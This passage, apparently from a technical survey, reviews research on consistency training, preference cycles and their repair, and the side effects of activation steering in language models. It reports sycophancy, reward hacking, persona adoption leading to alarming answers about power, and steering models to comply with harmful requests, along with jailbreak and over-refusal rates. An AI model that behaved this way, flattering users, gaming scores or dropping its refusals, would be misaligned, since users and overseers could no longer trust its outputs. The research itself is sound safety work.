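| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

On the four Gemma models, the two methods did about equally well, and general knowledge mostly held steady or improved a little. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model tested, activation-based training raised resistance to sycophancy by only 0.7 points, within the margin of error, and lowered its MMLU score by 2.5 points. Output-based training did better on both measures. It also did much better against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. In one test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, output-based training lowered the jailbreak success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, while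 activation-based training lowered it only to 52.2%. However, output-based training also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Activation-based training improved Gemma 2 2B less than half as much as patching did. One likely reason is that the researchers matched activations only over the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

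The training answers have to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker and older model, Gemini's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. A model's own clean answers already reflect its abilities, so training on them is useful for changing how consistently it chooses without changing what it can do.

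The two methods also change the network differently. During output-based training of Gemma 3 4B, the activations for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart even as the answers became more alike. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that the internal representations are consistent. An engineer using a probe to find a preference would have to refit it after such training.

### Matching other parts of the network

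*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two places to compare two runs besides the residual stream. One method matches the activations inside the feed-forward (MLP) parts of each layer. The other matches attention, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier token. Both methods train only small additions to the attention weights, so the model had to learn to route information in a way that kept the cue from disturbing the rest of the computation.

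The bias is how much more often a model picked a wrong answer when the user suggested it. If a model picks that answer 10% of the time without the suggestion and 55% with it, the bias is 45 percentage points. The first two columns below show what fraction of the original bias remained after training, averaged over five models with 4 to 27 billion weights. The last column shows how often the models agreed with a user's stated views on matters such as politics and philosophy, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

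| What training matches | Bias left on MMLU | Bias left on held-out questions | Agreement with the user's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Outputs | 0.95 | 0.78 | 78% |
| Residual stream | 0.03 | 0.04 | 80% |
| Feed-forward activations | 0.10 | 0.19 | 84% |
| Attention | 0.085 | 0.019 | 84% |

Matching any of the three internal targets almost eliminated the bias on questions with a right answer. On Gemma-3-27B, for example, the bias fell from 45.1 points to 2.7 with feed-forward matching and to 0.3 with attention matching.

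Output-based training barely worked here, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where it raised the same model's resistance by nearly 12 points. Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method on each model, whereas Gautam and colleagues gave every method one pass over the same 4,000 prompts. Output-based training may have needed a higher learning rate to work here.

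The last column matters most for preferences because its questions have no correct answer, and the improvement there is small. Output-based training looks best only because Gemma-3-27B's agreement rate dropped from 92% to 46%, while the other four models stayed between 83% and 93%. A model can thus learn to ignore a user who says "I think it's B" and still adapt its opinions to the person asking.

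Training against sycophancy reduced the models' general knowledge only slightly. Across the twenty combinations of model and method, the largest drop on MMLU was 1.5 points. Gautam and colleagues claim that every trained model stayed within 0.02% of its original performance, but their tables show larger drops. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B against a different problem by matching the residual stream, its MMLU score fell from 59.4% to 50.6%. Their average over three other tests is also doubtful for the two Gemma models, each of which has the same score to three decimals before training and after all eight training runs. The same training did change the models' MMLU scores, so the evaluation may have used the original weights by mistake.

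To see what training had changed inside Gemma-3-4B, the researchers then computed the average shift each method caused in the activations. At layer 13, the shifts from the three internal methods pointed in similar directions, with cosines of about 0.75, while the shift from output-based training was nearly perpendicular to them. The researchers also copied one activation, at layer 26 of the residual stream, from a model trained by residual-stream matching into the original model. On questions where training had changed the answer from the user's wrong one to the right one, this recovered 78% of the gain. The copied activation was different for every question, so a fixed steering vector might recover less.

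### Which cues should not matter?

Consistency training requires someone to decide which differences between prompts are irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to choose the clean prompts and the cues, and that a model might learn to ignore too much. The choice is easy for sums, since a user's guess has no bearing on 2 + 2, but it is often harder for preferences. A model should ignore "I like option A" in a maths test but take it into account when recommending a restaurant.

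A training pair from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows how quickly consistency training becomes contentious. In the clean prompt, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account or do something else with it. The wrapped prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Training teaches the model to give the same answer to both. That may be right for an emergency fund, because people keep it for bad times, but in most financial advice a client's attitude to risk should affect the recommendation.

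The same problem arises with roles. Gautam and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure, each harmless on its own. Given enough facts about a harmful figure, the model adopted that figure's identity 93% of the time and gave alarming answers about power. The researchers then applied output-based training with 200 prompts that contained facts about Hitler. Afterward, the model did not adopt the identity of any of the 44 figures tested, including the 43 it had not seen in training.

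Twenty of those figures were benign, such as Marie Curie and Mozart. Training on facts about Gandhi instead of Hitler had the same effect, so the model had learned to ignore biographical context in general. A developer of a customer service assistant would welcome that, but a teacher who supplies Curie's biography in order to interview her might not. Matching feed-forward activations also stopped the model from adopting identities, but lowered its average score for well-intentioned answers under the benign biographies from 90 to 60 out of 100.

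In another experiment, the cue was a user who kept rejecting the model's answers without giving a reason. Before training, Gemma-3-27B showed strong signs of distress in 62% of conversations by the twentieth rejection. Output-based training on calm replies reduced this to zero. But the trained model was more likely to accept misleading arguments, by 14.4 points on a test of biased reasoning. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to engage politely with whatever the user proposed. That is a good response to an objection given without reasons, but the model should disagree when the user's argument is false.

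### When the clean answer is bad

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that this could make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their data to avoid it. Africa and Mani, of the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the danger by fine-tuning open models to misbehave in specific ways and then applying seven kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues compared.

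In the models that the researchers had made sycophantic, activation-based training raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and failed to reduce it in 18 of 20 runs. Output-based training raised it by 10.0 points, but the direction of the change varied enough between runs that the increase could be due to chance. Both methods reduced other kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, fell by 55.2 points with activation-based training and 48.5 with output-based training. The broad misbehaviour that follows narrow harmful training fell by about 17 points with either method.

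Africa and Mani explain the difference by how stable each behaviour is. Their sycophantic models gave much the same validation and praise every time, so training for consistency reinforced it. Reward hacking took many forms, and a model trained for consistency can't keep all of them. They reconcile the result with Irpan and colleagues' by noting that the earlier study began with well-behaved models, whose clean answers were usually not sycophantic. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the clean prompt in their own example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives even a sycophantic model no opinion to agree with.

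Starting from a model already trained as an assistant also seems to help. In one comparison, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but left it almost unchanged in the assistant versions.

The other five methods use no wrapped prompts. Most generate one or more answers, then select, filter or revise them, and train on the result. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes misbehaviour more common if higher-scoring answers are more often bad, and less common if they are less often bad. In most of their experiments, the score had little connection with misbehaviour. Training on a single unselected answer also reduced reward hacking, so selection can't explain most of that effect. Selection and revision seem to matter more for sycophancy. Training on one unselected answer changed sycophancy by −0.7 points, compared with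 +4.2 when the model picked its most confident answer and +7.8 when it revised its own draft.

A model that learns from its own majority answers could entrench a cycle in the same way. The model described earlier picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 60%. Suppose a developer asks it each question three times and trains it to reproduce the majority answer. A rate of $p$ becomes $3p^2-2p^3$, so the three rates rise to 78%, 78% and 65%. The model is now more consistent in the sense that each answer is more predictable, but the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3.19 instead of 2.10, so its choices are further from any single ranking.

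### Does ignoring a cue produce a single ranking?

Training a model to ignore wording or order removes a cycle in its preferences only if wording or order caused the cycle. For example, a model that always picks the first option will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A if the pairs are presented in that order, which is a cycle. Training it to give the same answer whichever option comes first would force it to choose on some other basis, and the cycle might disappear. Similarly, if three wordings of a question each trigger a different ranking, training the model to treat all wordings like the first would leave one ranking.

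However, if the choices form a cycle under the clean wording, successful training copies that cycle into every other wording, and the log-odds still add up to 2.10 in each one. This is a realistic concern, because Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong stochastic transitivity even with the prompt and order fixed.

Transitivity doesn't guarantee stable answers either. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured three kinds of consistency separately, using models that are now old. The first, transitivity, is the share of random five-item sets in which the model's choices form no cycle. The second is how often a model makes the same choice when the two items swap places, and the third is how often it correctly reverses its answer when the question is reversed, for example from "better" to "worse". These are the results when models judged which of two summaries was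 more coherent.

| Model | No cycle among five items | Same choice in both orders | Correct reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| Deepseek-chat-v2 | 93.1% | 72.8% | 84.9% |
| Coin flips | 12% | 50% | 50% |

(The last row is a calculation. There are 1,024 ways to decide the ten comparisons among five items, and 120 of them form a ranking.)

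Mistral-7B almost never produced a cycle, yet it did little better than chance on the other two measures. A bias towards one position could produce this pattern. If a test always lists the items in the same order, a model that picks whichever comes first will rank them by their place in the list, with no cycles. Its choice will reverse whenever the two items swap places. High transitivity is therefore weak evidence of a preference unless the order also varies.

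Asking the models to reason step by step generally did not help and often made cycles more common. Mistral-7B's score on the first measure fell from 95.1% to 64.7%, and Deepseek-chat-v2's from 93.1% to 79.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning brings in different standards for different comparisons, perhaps clarity in one and completeness in the next. Recent models trained specifically to reason could behave differently.

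### Training on comparisons without conflicts

A more direct way to get transitive choices is to train on transitive examples. Developers often fine-tune a model on pairwise comparisons that can contradict one another. Liu and colleagues' method, REPAIR, estimates one ranking from all the comparisons. It then generates new comparisons that agree with that ranking, including pairs that nobody had compared, and trains the model on them. If the original data contain A over B, B over C and C over A, and the estimated ranking is A, B, C, the model trains on A over C instead of C over A.

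Liu and colleagues report that training in this way made models more consistent without reducing their agreement with human judgements. The models also did better when a sorting algorithm used them to compare items. Once A has been ranked over B and B over C, the algorithm places A over C without comparing them, so one inconsistent choice can put several items in the wrong place.

*ELSPR* (2025) filters the data instead of completing it. It arranges the comparisons as a graph, removes those that are not transitive, and fine-tunes evaluator models, which judge other models' answers, on the rest. The controls are evaluators trained on the raw data and on a random selection. The random selection helps separate the effect of removing contradictions from the effect of training on different data.

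Both methods concern judgements about which text is better or more relevant. To apply them to a model's choices between outcomes, researchers would have to show that the effect extends to options that weren't in the training data. They could hold back whole outcomes from training, ask the model about every triple that contains one, and add up the log-odds around each triple, which should come to zero. They would also have to check that the model is still decisive, because a model that picks at random between any two options has log-odds of zero everywhere and would pass this test without having any preferences.

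Another approach keeps cycles in the data and models them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that a reward model, which scores answers during training, can't represent cyclic preferences if it gives each answer a single score. The paper's alternative describes each answer with several numbers, so three answers can beat one another in turn, like rock, paper and scissors. On data built to contain cycles, it predicted unseen comparisons almost perfectly and did far better than a Bradley–Terry model. If people's judgements really are cyclic, because they care about different things in different comparisons, then REPAIR discards some of what they expressed. This matters more to a developer who wants a faithful model of the judges than to one who wants a system that acts on one ranking.

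### Repair with as few changes as possible

Someone who does want one ranking could try to change the existing preferences as little as possible. The pseudonymous blogger niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, draws preferences as a graph, with a dot for each option and an arrow from the preferred option to the other. Consistent preferences form a complete ranking, in which every option has an arrow to each one below it. The method repairs inconsistent preferences by choosing the ranking that requires adding and deleting the fewest arrows. Reversing a preference counts as one deletion and one addition.

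A cycle of three options has three equally small repairs. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one preference produces a ranking:

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

Every option comes first in one repair and last in another. The number of changes gives no reason to choose between them.

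Additional preferences can leave only one smallest repair. In one of niplav's examples with four options, the model prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, and C to D, but D to A. The only smallest repair is to reverse the preference for D over A, because every cycle passes through it. Such cases seem to be rare, though. In random graphs, the average number of equally small repairs rose from about 4 with three options to about 21 with five and 40 with six. One example with seven options and a single cycle has 49. These graphs have missing preferences, and some of the ambiguity comes from the many ways to fill them in.

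Filling gaps in an agent's preferences is not always an improvement. Thornley proposes agents designed to lack preferences between runs of different lengths. This method would give them a complete ranking, which would remove the property that is supposed to make them accept shutdown. Such agents would need a repair that removes preference cycles but keeps the intended gaps.

The method is also far too slow for long lists. niplav's program tries every possible ranking, 5,040 for seven options and more than 3.6 million for ten, and runs another slow calculation for each. For hundreds of outcomes, an engineer would need an approximation, such as the ranking that REPAIR estimates from the comparisons.

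The strength of each preference could help in choosing a repair. In the example at the start of this section, A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, but C beats A only 60% of the time. Reversing this weakest preference gives the ranking A, B, C, which seems reasonable if the 60% reflects noise around a single ranking. But the same rates also arise if the model switches among the three repairs in the table, following A, B, C in 40% of its choices, B, C, A in 30% and C, A, B in 30%. Choosing A, B, C would then keep the most common ranking and discard the ones behind 60% of the model's choices. Chawla and colleagues raise this concern about treating a model's preferences as a single function, since different users may endorse different rankings.

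The strength of a preference is also a poor guide to whether it is worth keeping. A model might have a weak preference for admitting a mistake and a strong preference for sounding confident, and the developer might want to keep the preference for admitting mistakes.

In the runaway car scenario, GPT-OSS 20B's preferences form a cycle in which it sacrifices the athlete before the executive, the executive before the old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. Reversing any one of these preferences produces a transitive ranking. Reversing the first gives the athlete the most protection, reversing the second gives it to the executive, and reversing the third gives it to the old woman. Whoever makes the repair therefore has to decide on moral grounds whom the car should spare.

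## What does editing cost in other abilities and behaviours?

An intervention that changes a network's preference may also change how well it does arithmetic, how it writes letters or whether it refuses dangerous requests. Any unintended change is a side effect. Some are harmless and a few are welcome, but an engineer who tests only the target preference won't find any of them.

### Measuring side effects

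The most common check is to run a capability benchmark, such as MMLU for general knowledge or GSM8K for school mathematics, with and without the intervention and compare the scores. Researchers also check fluency, either by having people or another language model rate the model's output, or by computing perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. If the model typically gives each correct next token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. A rise in perplexity means that the model's predictions have got worse.

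A model can keep its test scores and still treat its users differently. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models with 2 to 8 billion weights towards one goal at a time, such as inventing fewer facts, and then measured behaviour in other areas of safety. Their 18 datasets cover nine areas, including bias, moral judgement and flattery. They summarise the unintended changes as

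$$\text{entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$ and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target area. If one score rises by 10 points, another falls by 10 and a third stays the same, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 8.2 points.

Some of the changes were large. Scores for social behaviour, which cover faults such as flattering users or needlessly prolonging a conversation, got worse by up to 76%. Steering that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests lowered its scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering meant to reduce invented facts moved political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. These are the largest changes across many combinations of model, method and goal, so a typical change is smaller.

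A fourth measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's output probabilities before and after the intervention:

$$D=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the original and new probabilities of token $i$. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 70% and 30% to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.12. In their standard set-up, Siu and colleagues rejected any steering setting with an average divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Divergence can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Researchers also have to measure it on prompts where the preference should not matter, because a successful edit has to change the output where it does matter.

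Anyone editing a preference should also test the model's other preferences. Making a model more patient about money might also change how it ranks jobs or cities, and neither a knowledge test nor a fluency score would reveal that change.

### A changed preference or a failure to answer?

Suppose steering makes a model pick the intended option more often, but also makes it produce more nonsense. A simple count of intended answers mixes the two effects. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate them by comparing two matched answers to the same question, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

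$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P_+}{P_-},\qquad \text{competence}=\log\frac{P_++P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}.$$

(Xu and colleagues call the second quantity utility, but it has nothing to do with the utilities of options.) In this invented example, a model should answer with one of two letters but sometimes writes something else:

| | Target answer | Opposite answer | Anything else | Preference | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
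| Before steering | 40% | 50% | 10% | −0.22 | 2.20 |
| After steering | 48% | 12% | 40% | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The vector changes the preference a great deal but also does serious damage. The target answer's share of valid answers rises from 44% to 80%, while the share of answers that are valid falls from 90% to 60%. An engineer who counted only target answers could miss both effects, because their share of all answers rises only from 40% to 48%.

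The competence score works better for one-letter answers than for long ones. It counts only two particular texts as valid, so a steered model that wrote a third, equally good restaurant review would appear to have lost competence.

Xu and colleagues measured preference and competence in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B while varying the strength of three kinds of intervention: a steering vector, fine-tuning of the weights in a single part of a layer, and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. They varied the strength by multiplying the steering vector or the trained weight change by a number $m$. All three interventions gave similar curves. Preference changed in proportion to $m$ at first and then levelled off, while competence was highest near $m=0$ and fell as the intervention grew stronger in either direction. Lasting changes to the weights therefore involved much the same trade-off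 as temporary changes to the activations.

They suggest that a network's activations normally stay within a limited region, and that later layers handle activations outside it badly. In their model, a factor $D(m)$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the intervention pushes the activations out of this region. It multiplies both the effect on preference and the model's competence:

$$\text{preference}=(\alpha m+\beta)\,D(m)+b,\qquad \text{competence}=\beta_u D(m)+b_u.$$

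For a simple case, let $D(m)=1/(1+m^2/4)$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta_u=3$, and set the other constants to zero.

| Strength $m$ | $D(m)$ | Preference | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 65% |

Going from 1 to 2 strengthens the preference slightly but has noticeable side effects. At 4, the preference is no stronger than at 1, but far more answers are invalid.

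Curves of this form fitted the measurements closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most settings, so they are useful for choosing a steering strength. But the close fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because the fitted version of $D(m)$ has three adjustable constants for each direction of steering and could match many smooth declines, whatever caused them.

### Which behaviours change together

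*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of untargeted behaviours. It covers 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they could reliably steer (about 50 per model), the researchers generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths. Another language model then scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

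Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. The researchers steered each behaviour as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent, so weaker steering should have smaller effects.

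Most of these side effects follow a few patterns. One pattern, from elaborate to terse, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model. Steering that makes answers more detailed also tends to make the model take more initiative and explain more, and steering toward terseness does the reverse. Answer length explains at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern isn't only about length. Roughly half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged when the researchers remove this pattern from the data, so an engineer can't avoid all side effects by controlling for detail.

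Side effects can also depend on which of two behaviours is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. A common safety check, which assumes that steering vectors with a high cosine similarity have similar effects, can't predict these opposite effects because the cosine is the same in both directions. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. A low cosine with the refusal vector also didn't guarantee that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

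Ong and colleagues then tried to predict side effects without steering the model. They recorded activations from ordinary text at the layer where they would add the vector and at a later layer, and fitted a linear map $T$ from the first to the second. They also fitted a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$ at the later layer. For a steering vector $v_i$, the predicted effect on behaviour $j$ is

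$$\hat M_{ij}=r_j\cdot (Tv_i).$$

The map estimates what the vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how much of behaviour $j$ it then contains. Swapping the two behaviours gives a different result, so the method can predict opposite effects.

The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39 for behaviours the method had not seen steered, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the ordinary cosine. Two halves of the measurements agreed at 0.79 to 0.91, so the method missed much of what could be predicted. The method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time for the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that probes could detect well, though the method produces forecasts for all 67.

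The size of an effect depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes in general, and a simple average over earlier experiments identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. The method can therefore help choose which behaviours to test first, but it can't replace the tests. The scores also come from a language model. A second model's scores closely matched them, but blind human ratings reproduced the ordering for only four of fifteen prominent behaviours.

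### Steering against prompting

Prompting can also change a model's behaviour, so the damage from steering matters most in comparison with the damage from prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods for making the answers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B express one of up to 500 concepts. They combined eleven measures of side effects into one score, with equal weights. The measures cover fluency, relevance to the request, instruction following, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and needless refusals.

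On neither model did any activation-steering method express the concepts more strongly than prompting without a larger combined side effect. This doesn't mean that prompting won on every measure. These are results for Gemma-2-2B on English prompts, where each score runs from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
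| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR learns a steering direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token. Its outputs expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt's did, but lost more than four times as much relevance. The simplest method, which adds the difference between two average activations, did worse than the prompt in every column. Many of the experiments on preferences use these difference vectors or vectors from linear probes. Yang and colleagues found that learned interventions generally had better trade-offs than vectors computed directly from activations.

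The comparison used layer 20 of both models for every single-layer method, although one model has 26 layers and the other has 42. The best layer for steering varies between models and behaviours, so some methods might have done better at another layer. The comparison also concerns putting a concept into text, not choosing between options. None of the eleven measures gives a method a higher score for having an effect that lasts longer than an instruction's.

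Side effects also varied with the language of the prompt. The researchers derived their interventions from one set of examples and tested them on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference between averages, the gain was 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the others. Of the 13 methods compared, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English. A developer who tests an edit only in English could therefore see the gain but miss most of the damage.

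### The usable range of strengths

Since stronger steering does more damage, an engineer could set an acceptable loss in advance and steer as strongly as that limit allows. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried this on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The seven behaviours included flattery, refusal and favouring immediate rewards over later ones, which is a preference in the sense used here. The steering vectors were differences between average activations. Raj tested each behaviour in both directions, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

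For each combination, Raj first chose the best layer and then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2, where 1 is the average length of the seven behaviours' vectors at that layer. He accepted a strength if the loss on each of three tests of knowledge and common sense stayed within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. He kept the accepted strength with the largest effect, then checked its effect and losses on new questions.

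| Allowed loss | Combinations with an acceptable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Across all the chosen settings, steering raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points in the first test and 12.4 in the second. Most failures came from losses in accuracy. The 1-point limit on those losses is statistically strict, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changed 8% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for better and half for worse, accuracy would stay the same, but the pessimistic estimate would still show a loss of more than 1 point.

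Other abilities declined even when edits stayed within budget. At the settings chosen for a 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 mathematics questions, so the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations, but an average loss of 10 points is hard to dismiss. The three protected tests are multiple-choice, whereas a GSM8K problem requires several correct steps in a row, so a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error.

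The behaviours also changed less predictably when the models wrote freely. Steering raised and lowered flattery as intended, but hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4 whether Raj steered towards it or away from it. A preference that researchers have edited and tested with forced choices could fail in the same way when the model has to write a plan.

### Steering with less damage

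Several methods try to produce the same change in behaviour with less damage to other abilities and behaviours. Xu and colleagues' method, SPLIT, addresses this damage during training, by teaching the intervention to widen the gap between the two matched answers while keeping both probable. For steering vectors on Gemma-2-9B, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction following and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the next best training method. When the intervention changed weights instead, SPLIT scored 1.62, slightly below that method's 1.64.

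Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, correct for the geometry of the activations. Ordinary steering treats a change of a given size as equally harmful in every direction. Their method, COAST, instead calculates the damage from moving an activation $h$ to $x$ as

$$J=(x-h)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x-h),$$

where $\Sigma$ records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. If $\Sigma$ assigns 4 to one direction and 1 to another, one unit of movement costs four times as much along the first. (The matrix $C$ in ROME protects frequently used directions in a similar way.) COAST keeps the length of the activation fixed, requires a chosen degree of alignment with the target direction, and searches for the point with the smallest $J$ that meets both conditions.

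Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models by steering them to comply with harmful requests. At the same success rate, the models' accuracy on six small benchmarks was up to 20% better with COAST than with plain vector addition. Most of that improvement appears to come from keeping the activation at its normal length. Slerp, a simpler method that rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length, had average accuracy within about 0.3 points of COAST on every model. The benchmarks have about 100 questions each, so differences that small mean little.

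Their estimate of damage also correlated strongly with lost accuracy (below −0.9 on each benchmark). But both grow as steering gets stronger, so the correlation would be high even if the weighting by $\Sigma$ added nothing. They didn't measure effects on untargeted behaviours such as flattery or political bias.

Another approach limits the change in the output directly. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MISVO, which adds a vector just before the model computes its token scores and adjusts it for each prompt to raise the rating a separate reward model gives the answer. MISVO penalises half the variance of the changes in the token scores, weighted by the original probabilities. For small changes, this is close to the KL divergence. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and steering raises the score of one by 1, the penalty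 is 0.125 and the true divergence is about 0.111. If steering raises both scores by 1, the probabilities stay the same and the penalty is zero, although the vector may be long.

On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-weight model, this penalty reduced the divergence per answer from 162.2 to 47.5, and the average reward was slightly higher (9.60 rather than 9.31). A penalty on the vector's length kept the divergence below 1 but lowered the reward to 8.39, less than the 8.89 from sampling 256 unsteered answers and keeping the best. MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, though in one of those six it tied with choosing the best of many unsteered answers.

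A divergence of 47.5 is still substantial. It comes to about 0.09 per token when spread over 512 tokens, the longest answer allowed, which is close to the limit that Siu and colleagues used. The researchers checked repetition and whether answers stayed on topic, but not general capabilities or untargeted behaviours. In the preference task, the same reward model guided the steering and scored the result, so its mistakes could have inflated the score. Because MISVO fits new vectors for every prompt, it can't by itself give a model a lasting preference.

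A third way to reduce damage is to leave most tokens alone. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. They compared a fixed vector, added at every token, with two methods that act only when a token's position $\rho$ along the steering direction $v$ falls below a threshold $m$. One moves such tokens to a fixed target. The other reflects them across the threshold:

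$$h' = h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,v \quad\text{if } \rho<m.$$

With $m=2$ and $\alpha=1$, a token at −1 moves to 5, a token at 1.9 moves to 2.1, and a token at 3 stays at 3. The idea resembles the cap on the Assistant Axis.

All three methods largely restored the behaviour on Llama, with honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores of 71 to 78. Coherence was between 87 and 95, partly because the researchers only considered settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. The methods differed in how they affected other abilities and longer conversations. The fixed vector lowered scores the most on MMLU and two tests of general helpfulness, and made the model repeat itself within and across replies. The selective methods lowered scores less and caused less repetition. Reflection was the most reliable, while the fixed-target method reduced capability only when steering Llama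 towards honesty.

Reflection also suits consistent preferences better than the fixed-target method because it has no jump at the threshold. With a threshold of 2 and a target of 5, the fixed-target method moves a token from 1.9 to 5 but leaves one at 2.1 unchanged, so a slight change in wording could cause a large change in the activations. The experiments didn't test this advantage or track a wide range of untargeted behaviours.

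### Many edits to the same weights

Steering usually adds one vector, but repairing preferences by editing weights may take many edits. In the earlier example with 500 ranked outcomes, reversing one choice without creating cycles took at least 499 changes. If each edit makes only one of these changes, every edit after the first alters weights that earlier edits have already changed.

The small key–value store used to explain ROME shows how this goes wrong. The edit to the key (1, 1) also raised the value for (1, 0) from 2 to 3. Suppose the engineer makes a second edit to restore that value to 2.

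| Matrix | Key (1, 1) | Key (1, 0) | Key (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the first edit: (3, 2) | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| After the second edit: (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second edit, with the first protected: (2, 3) | 5 | 2 | −1 |

The ordinary second edit undoes half of the first and unintentionally changes a third value. Such errors accumulate over many edits. If each edit adds an independent error of the same size, the total after 1,000 edits is about 32 times one error, because the total grows with the square root of the number of edits. If the errors all point in the same direction, the total is 1,000 times one error. Edits that all move the same preference could be closer to the second case.

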